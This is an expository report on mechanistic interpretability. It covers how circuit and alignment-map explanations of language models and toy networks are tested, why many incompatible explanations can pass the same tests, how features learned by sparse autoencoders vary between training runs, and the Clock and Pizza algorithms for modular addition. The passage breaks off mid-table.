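# What mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour can and cannot support: trust, diagnosis and intervention when many mechanisms fit

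## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. People design the procedure that trains a network but not the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, so researchers have to work that method out afterwards. The field has roots in studies of image classifiers and now deals mostly with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of the work aims to make models safer, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as an open question whether understanding a model's workings does so.

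Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour often pass the same tests. How much this matters depends on what the tests measure and what the explanation will be used for.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who has a network already has all the low-level causal facts about it, including every multiplication. Those facts alone don't help a human reader understand the network. A mechanistic explanation therefore has to simplify them, but it must still match what happens inside the network and not just describe a plausible way to do the task.

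### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Neurons, which are grouped in blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work at a single position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activations. Because heads and MLPs add to the stream, a researcher can delete or swap one head's contribution without changing the rest, at least until later layers respond to the change.

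### An algorithm and a place where it runs

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a "what", an algorithm that reproduces the behaviour, and a "where", which ties the algorithm's steps to particular parts of the network. An explanation needs both, because an algorithm that isn't tied to any parts is only a guess about the behaviour, and listing the parts doesn't show what they compute.

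Researchers can start from either half. On the circuit-first route they look for a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that produces the behaviour, and then try to interpret what each part of it does. On the algorithm-first route they write down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate variables and search the network for activations that play the part of those variables. The search needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into values of the variables. To test the map, a researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites the activations that supposedly hold one variable with those from a run on another input, and compares the network's output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The share of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. (Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, makes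 this kind of match precise.)

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call the routes reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, while Sun and Toneva (2026) use the terms bottom-up and top-down methods in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), has separate tracks for locating circuits and locating variables.

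On the circuit-first route, software can find the circuit, but interpreting it still takes a good deal of human judgement. The algorithm-first route requires judgement at the start, because no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try. Sun and Toneva add that a successful alignment is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the network to be running the algorithm.

### Testing a circuit

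The usual example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which applies the circuit-first approach to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

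Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour in three steps. The model finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads that carry out most of this process. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use that mark to turn attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Most of the remaining heads support these steps, but a few make the right answer less likely.

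Testing such a claim requires changing the model's internal activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, since later components may depend on a head's usual level of activity. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. When they ablated every head outside the circuit this way, the logit gap was still 87% of the full model's. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's outputs.

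The 87% depends on what Wang and colleagues ablated and how. They left the MLPs running throughout, and the ablated heads still supplied their averages, so this is not a stand-alone circuit, one that performs the task with everything outside it set to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the same IOI circuit scores systematically lower when values from other individual sentences replace the averages, and that the score changes again when the ablation targets connections instead of whole components. A faithfulness score therefore means little without its ablation method. The paper also argues that the original team might have settled on a different circuit, and so on a different algorithm, had they ablated differently.

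Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other, replaces a chosen component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from one name towards the other. The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects English text will not show up, however much the model depends on it, because both prompts are in English.

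The direction of the copying also matters. Pasting activations from the intact prompt into a run on the altered one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting the other way tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one works, and corrupting either one alone has no visible effect.

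Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Write M for the model's performance on a task:

- sufficiency = M with everything outside the circuit replaced ÷ M with nothing replaced
- necessity = 1 − (M with the circuit replaced ÷ M with nothing replaced)

By this measure, the IOI circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, but the Name Mover Heads as a group have a necessity of only about 0.05. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers, the logit gap fell by just 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, did the copying instead. The Name Movers do contribute in a normal run. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

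Such cases also affect which circuit a search returns. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that where either of two branches would suffice, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains only one, and which one is arbitrary. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage must contain both.

### Equivalent with respect to which tests?

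Two explanations are functionally equivalent if they give the same results on a stated set of tests. With real networks, the margin within which two results count as the same must also be stated. All the explanations that are functionally equivalent on those tests form an equivalence class. If the margins stay fixed, adding a test can split a class but cannot merge two, because explanations that differ on one test still differ after another is added.

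Wang and colleagues used knockouts to distinguish two circuits that faithfulness alone could not separate. They compared their circuit with a smaller one that lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, and found the two about equally faithful. They then knocked out the same groups of heads in each circuit and in the full model. The smaller circuit failed under knockouts that the model withstood, while the larger circuit still performed much like the model. A more aggressive search then found sets of heads whose removal separated even the larger circuit from the model, by as much as 87% of the original logit gap.

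A new test can distinguish between candidate mechanisms only if they predict different results for it, so more of the same data may not help. Consider two rules for IOI, "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause". Both give the same answer on every sentence from the original templates, so more of those sentences would not distinguish between them. Their results differ on sentences that Wang and colleagues built so that the other name also occurs twice, such as "John and Mary went out; Mary was tired; John gave a drink to". The subject rule still gives "Mary", but the occurs-once rule gives no answer. On sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time, compared with under 1% normally, which does not fully match either rule.

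The IOI rules meet the weakest of four standards of equivalence, which requires the same outputs on a dataset. The second standard requires the same outputs on all inputs. The third is stricter still and requires the same responses to interventions, so the outputs must also match after someone changes corresponding internal steps. The fourth requires the same algorithm. Papers do not always state which standard they use, and the standards differ greatly even for a very small function.

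### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which might be called the exclusion formula. Another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), the two-case formula.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Exclusion formula | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Two-case formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
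| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

These four rows cover every possible input, so the formulas always give the same output, and no dataset of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. We now switch off a AND b in the exclusion formula and a AND NOT b in the two-case formula by fixing each of these intermediate steps at 0.

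| a | b | XOR | Exclusion formula, a AND b off | Two-case formula, a AND NOT b off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |

The damaged exclusion formula has become plain OR and is wrong on (1, 1). The damaged two-case formula detects only "b without a" and is wrong on (1, 0). More generally, fixing any one intermediate step of the exclusion formula at 0 or 1 produces a column of outputs that no such change to the two-case formula can produce.

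A researcher who tests an explanation of a trained XOR network by switching parts off must first decide which activations count as "a AND b", because the network's neurons carry no labels. The experiment therefore tests the formula and the alignment map together. Méloux and colleagues found maps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy for two different XOR algorithms in one small network.

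### When is it the same algorithm?

Two programs can respond identically to a set of interventions and still use different algorithms. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can compute each remainder by division or by repeated subtraction. Overwriting only the remainders gives identical results in both versions. The difference appears when someone tries to change a single subtraction, because the division version has no such step.

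Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, use this pair to argue that no precise relation captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". Most mathematicians would call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but someone who has to run them on a processor that cannot divide has good reason to count them as two. On their view, sameness depends on the purpose, and no single definition serves every purpose. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) does define a relation, but only for programs that compute functions such as XOR on bit strings of fixed length, and it claims to capture the intuition only "to a reasonable degree".

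For neural networks, Sun and Toneva propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested a measure based on this idea on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six hand-written methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. The score, which is 1 when two methods' networks are indistinguishable, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Whether the four sorting methods count as one algorithm or four therefore depends on how fine a distinction one needs.

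### Trust, diagnosis and intervention

That depends on the use. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include predicting what models will do in unseen situations, monitoring them for dangerous cognition, and modifying their internal mechanisms. This report considers trust, diagnosis and intervention.

Trust means relying on a model for untested inputs because of what researchers know about its mechanism. Unlike a language model, an XOR network can be tested on every possible input, since there are only four, so the choice between the formulas makes no difference to trust in an undamaged network.

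Diagnosis means finding what inside the network caused a particular failure. Suppose an XOR network begins to answer 1 on (1, 1), but its final combining step still works. If the network runs the exclusion formula, the step a AND b has failed to switch on. If it runs the two-case formula, one of the two cases has wrongly switched on.

Intervention means changing the network's internals so that its behaviour changes only in the intended way. In the faulty XOR network, the exclusion formula implies that a step should be strengthened, while the two-case formula implies that one should be suppressed, even though the two formulas agree on every output of a healthy network.

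## How many explanations pass the same tests

The XOR example compared two formulas chosen by hand. Méloux and colleagues studied trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation and count how many fit.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

One of their networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. On the circuit-first route, they tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left on the XOR data. 85 circuits made no errors. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits as logic gates. Working forwards from the inputs, they identified every gate that fitted each neuron's activations and followed each choice through to the output. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

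A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. One first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when exactly one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To interpret it as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off between "on" and "off". With a low cut-off the neuron computes "not both", and with a higher one it computes "neither". Both choices lead to a complete account of XOR, and this circuit has 24 such accounts. The test is lenient because it only checks that the gates fit the activations while the network runs undisturbed.

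The algorithm-first route uses a stricter test, based on swapped activations. Méloux and colleagues aligned two different XOR algorithms with the same network that has 85 circuits, and found 159 perfect alignment maps in total.

They also tried all 56 XOR formulas that the other network's depth allows. Only four aligned with the network, through 12 maps in total, so the swap test ruled out the other 52. The four are closely related, since all of them combine "both" and "either" or the negations of these, like the exclusion formula, and none uses the two-case formula. Two of them differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1, so a neuron that computes "both" under one formula computes "not both" under the other. Few people would call these rival explanations, so the raw totals overstate the problem. The maps do disagree about location, since some assign "either" to one neuron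 and others assign it to another.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true counts are higher, because the search had to skip the densest circuits.

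Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. A network that has to learn more tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are far wider than these networks but also have far more tasks to learn, so the toy results don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

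*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar small networks, confirms the effect of width. Training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks had one causal pathway but more and more redundant circuits, so finding many circuits does not always mean there are many separate causes.

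Méloux and colleagues also tested a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three and a single output. They searched only the narrow final part, feeding it the activations that the earlier layers produce on real images, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209. The ambiguity remained with realistic inputs, although the part they searched was still tiny.

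### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. They treat the model as a graph with about 32,500 connections, or edges, between its components. Their method extends DiscoGP, a search algorithm from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), and works as follows:

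1. Give every edge an adjustable score, and turn the score into an on/off switch with some random noise. An edge that is off passes on zero.
2. Run the model on IOI sentences with only the "on" edges, and adjust the scores to reduce a penalty. The penalty grows if the circuit makes mistakes, if it keeps many edges, or if the rest of the model can still do the task without it.
3. Save the resulting circuit, R, and start again with an extra penalty on any edge that R already uses.

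In symbols, the search minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

where L_overlap adds up, over the edges in R, the estimated probability that the new circuit keeps each one, and divides by the total number of edges. The λs set how much each penalty counts.

For IOI this produced two stand-alone circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
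| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the right name scores above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of the circuits, 96 (4.1%) appear in both. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would give, but still very small. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, the same method found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies above 90%.

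Much of the difference comes from the overlap penalty. Without it, two IOI circuits from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges. A and B also have far more components in common than edges. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components that either uses appear in both. They largely connect the same components differently. The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits with different structures may still compute the same thing.

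Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged more than 900 edges each, but only 20 edges appeared in every circuit found without the penalty, and only 11 in every circuit found with it. The researchers conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

However, adding more circuits can only shrink the set of edges common to all of them, so the overlap should be compared with chance. Even three random sets of this size would usually share no more than one edge, and 20 would almost certainly share none. Twenty random sets would together cover about 14,300 edges, while the penalised circuits covered only 7,382. The searches therefore drew on a limited part of the model and kept including a few particular edges despite the penalty.

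The result also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. They treat the higher overlap as a side effect of matching behaviour unrelated to the task. But matching every probability is a stricter test than choosing between two names, and overlap would also rise if the stricter test ruled out more circuits.

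Some searches give much more consistent results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things. Three searches with different random seeds and example sentences found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. The search is repeatable, but a repeatable search can still miss other circuits that would pass the same tests. ACDC, an older method, usually gives the same circuit each time. The order of attention heads within a layer has no meaning in the model, yet Chen and colleagues got different circuits just by changing the order in which ACDC visited them.

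### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such pairs. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, and a circuit's output is the sum of these amounts over its edges. Two circuits with no edges in common can then have the same total. As the number of edges grows, there are soon more possible circuits than distinguishable totals, so some circuits must share a total.

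Take nine edges that add 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 units to the right name's lead over the wrong one. There are 84 ways to choose three of them, but only 19 possible totals, from 6 to 24. At least one total must therefore belong to five or more circuits. In fact, eight circuits add up to 15, including these three, which have no edges in common:

- 1 + 6 + 8 = 15
- 2 + 4 + 9 = 15
- 3 + 5 + 7 = 15

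If a lead of 12 is enough to produce the right name reliably, all three circuits pass.

Real contributions are not whole numbers, so the proof sorts the totals into boxes of width δ. Let E be the number of edges, s the number in each circuit, and B the largest amount that any edge adds to any score. Let D be the number of scores on which the circuits must agree, which is the number of prompts times the scores per prompt. The number of boxes, K, is at most

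K ≤ (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits of size s than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box, and their totals then differ by at most δ on every score. To guarantee that the two have few edges in common, the proof needs a stronger condition:

(number of circuits of size s) / K > 1 + V

Here V is the number of circuits that overlap heavily with any given circuit. When the condition holds, some box contains too many circuits for them all to be near-copies of each other. If a circuit's scores each differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the scores of the model's top two tokens, the circuit predicts the same token as the model.

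The difficulty is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with D. If the nine edges also had to match on a second prompt, with contributions in the same range, there would be 19 × 19 = 361 boxes for 84 circuits, so a match would not be guaranteed. For GPT-2 small, the proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP, 156 in total. If δ equals the largest single contribution, the boxes outnumber the circuits after about 20 prompts, even with one score per prompt and the most favourable circuit size. Chen and colleagues do not check whether their condition holds for GPT-2.

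Two circuits that match each other may both be wrong. In the example, 1 + 2 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 4 both give 8, short of the required 12. The proof avoids this by assuming the circuits' scores are close to the full model's. It also assumes that contributions add up, which is doubtful when a circuit switches off about 97% of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that low-overlap circuits are common in large networks, but the evidence that GPT-2 contains them comes from the experiments.

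### Can do the task, or does do it?

Chen and colleagues go further and say that such circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". If so, they differ from backup heads, which take over after damage. Perfect accuracy in isolation is weak evidence for this, because the search can choose 1,000 edges out of 32,500 in roughly 10^1,900 ways, and picking the ones that give the right answers is a form of training.

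Earlier work shows that this kind of selection can produce abilities the full network did not have. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) searched for good subnetworks inside image classifiers with random, untrained weights. In wide and deep enough networks, the best subnetworks did as well as a fully trained network. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation. Starting from a single layer of random weights and ready-made word representations, they found subnetworks that reached 98% and 92% of the performance of two trained models.

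Méloux and colleagues likewise found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. GPT-2 is trained, so its circuits are more likely to reflect something the model learned. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much of the 100% comes from the search alone.

The better evidence for Chen and colleagues comes from testing the rest of the model, known as the complement. GPT-2 does slightly worse than guessing when either circuit A or circuit B is removed. If the search had merely assembled parts the model doesn't use, removing them should have done little harm.

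Testing the rest of the network can also separate candidate explanations that look identical when tested on their own. In a toy XOR network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found several sets of neurons with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. One set scored best on further tests of whether the rest of the network could produce or disrupt the behaviour. Versions of that set with different connections still had equal scores.

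For GPT-2, though, the low complement scores are partly a result of the search, which penalises a circuit if its complement can still do the task. Removing more than 1,000 edges might also do a lot of damage wherever they are. In a useful comparison, the animacy study found that removing its top-20 circuit from GPT-2 cut faithfulness to 0.014, while removing comparison sets left it above 0.7.

The complement scores also create a problem for the idea of two independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a complete second mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task, but its accuracy falls to 46%. B may depend on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other remaining edges may interfere with B, so that it works only when everything else is switched off. Removing only the edges that A doesn't share with B would help distinguish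 these explanations. Under either one, this is not simple overdetermination, where losing one pathway leaves another intact.

### The three-edge circuit

The 11 edges common to all 20 penalised circuits score above 90% on IOI by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched within them for the smallest circuit that still works, and found one with three edges that reaches 86.7%. The edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in the second-to-last layer, then to the output. The edge into the head supplies only the content that the head copies, not the information that determines where the head attends.

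This is very different from the process Wang and colleagues described, since nothing in the chain detects the repeated name. They also list this head among the few that make the right answer less likely. Possibly, with nothing to direct its attention, the head attends to all the words about equally and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" ends up with the lower score. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the answer by a method the full model does not use, since in a normal run the same head mostly lowers the score of "Mary".

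Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, but the model depends on the edges jointly. A researcher who tested them one at a time would miss this.

It is harder to explain why removing two edges does so much more damage than removing one. The usual explanation, redundancy, is that the model can make up for one loss but not two, which would make sense if the three edges worked in parallel. In a chain, however, cutting any one edge already stops everything that flows along the chain, so a second cut can only do harm by some other route. The edge into the first MLP has many such routes, because that MLP feeds much of the network.

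The other two edges belong to the same head. Once the head's direct edge to the output is removed, cutting off its content can affect the output only through what the head passes to the last two MLPs and the heads of the final layer. Yet this second cut lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. That is well below guessing, so the damaged model tends to produce the wrong name instead of performing at chance. Every pair gives almost the same score, which suggests that the model fails in the same way each time. Restoring the head's output to each later component in turn would show where the failure arises.

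Chen and colleagues also tested whether a circuit can avoid the three edges altogether. When they barred the search from using these edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names, the search found good circuits without the three edges for each order. They conclude that the edges can be avoided.

But splitting the sentences makes the task much easier. In "Jason and Dustin found a necklace; Dustin gave it to", the answer is the name that comes first, as it is in every sentence with that order. In the other group, the answer is always the name that comes second. A circuit could answer correctly throughout either group by using position alone, without detecting any repetition. The evidence still suggests that these edges matter for the task as a whole.

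### Do features come out the same each time?

Circuits can also be made of features, which are directions in a model's activations that seem to stand for concepts. The usual way to find them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

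Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h.

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. Standard SAEs fall well short of this in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its match pointed in a similar enough direction. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, a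 small language model, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

Some of these unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal language, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature that matched it most closely in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short linking words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

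Later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. About 52% of features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features but did not eliminate them.

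Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. These mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation.

Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of features may describe the same region, just as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same flat surface. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but disagreed about the 20. Such data can identify the plane but not the individual features in it. The experiment shows that this can cause instability, though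 not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that would help with the GPT-2 circuits too. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic methods could still produce high-scoring descriptions of many features. Agreement between runs therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, while plausible descriptions did not.

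*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure this agreement, and newer methods try to improve it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the single encoding step with a separate optimisation for each activation vector. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between the learned features was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE methods, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the tool rather than the model. But a more repeatable SAE can capture less of the model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the oldest type of SAE was by far the most repeatable, with 81% of features stable and only 0.3% unstable. It captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for a less repeatable type that used about as many features at a time.

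## The view that each behaviour has one real mechanism, which better tests can find

Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 interpretations for the circuits of one small XOR network and took the number as evidence against a unique explanation. A realist about mechanisms would attribute the number to inadequate tests. On this view, a network reaches its answers in one particular way, and better tests should rule out candidates until only the true account is left.

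The argument is that a trained network is a fixed mathematical object, which researchers can study more completely than most sciences can study their subjects. They have all the low-level facts about it, and they can repeat any run exactly and change any number partway through. If two explanations disagree about what happens inside, some measurement should show which one is wrong. If no measurement could, the two may describe the same mechanism in different words, like the XOR formulas that differed only in which activations counted as 0 and which as 1.

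If this view is right, suitable measurements should reveal when networks really use different algorithms, and many circuits that look different should turn out to compute the same thing.

### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of realism they call the Explanatory View. They reason that the world contains regularities, and so does data drawn from it. A network that handles new inputs correctly must have learned some of these regularities during training. It therefore has internal structure, and a description of that structure can be shorter than a list of every input and output. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation". They think researchers should extract this explanation rather than settle for one that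 merely fits the outputs.

Their definition of success, explanatory faithfulness, is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, which compares only outputs. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M, on a given data distribution, to the extent that the intermediate activations E predicts at each layer match M's.

Matching a predicted value of "a AND b" to a neuron's activation requires an alignment map, and the small XOR network had perfect maps for two different algorithms. Both algorithms could therefore meet the definition unless it also restricts which maps are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the ur-explanation is unique, but they argue in the main text only that there is structure to find, and the footnote that should point to the argument for uniqueness has a broken cross-reference.

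They also concede that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and wants to do, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a crude intervention. This is compatible with realism, because a coarse description and a fine one can both be true of the same network. A more serious concession is that the true account may be of little use to anyone. Some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and others may use concepts that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that this last case is rare, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they do not argue for it.

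### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers could test the first prediction on modular addition, which wraps around as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add modulo 59. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so they could check every sum.

Their two main networks both place the 59 numbers around a circle. Each network represents the number a by a list of values, called its embedding, which is roughly (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.

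Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, where 1 lies. Step 2 multiplies values from a by values from b. Attention can do this because it scales the content it moves by a weight that depends on the inputs.

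One of the two networks had its attention fixed at a constant, so it could not multiply in this way. Zhong and colleagues found that it used another method, the Pizza algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle.
3. Double the angle of this midpoint.
4. Score each possible answer by how well its direction matches the result.

Doubling the angle works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 5 + 8 both give 1. The first pair's midpoint lies at 15° and the second's at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling these angles gives 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

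The network can double an angle t with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily produce absolute values. Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, but they didn't work out how its neurons do this. The algorithm was therefore fully tested while one of its steps still needed its own explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that step.

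The Pizza method has a weakness. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 lie opposite each other on the clock, so all three midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8, 10 and 0. Its scores show this weakness as an extra factor:

- Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

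### Measuring the difference

Both networks get every sum right, so their answers alone cannot show which algorithm each one uses. Zhong and colleagues used several other measurements:

| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Trained attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

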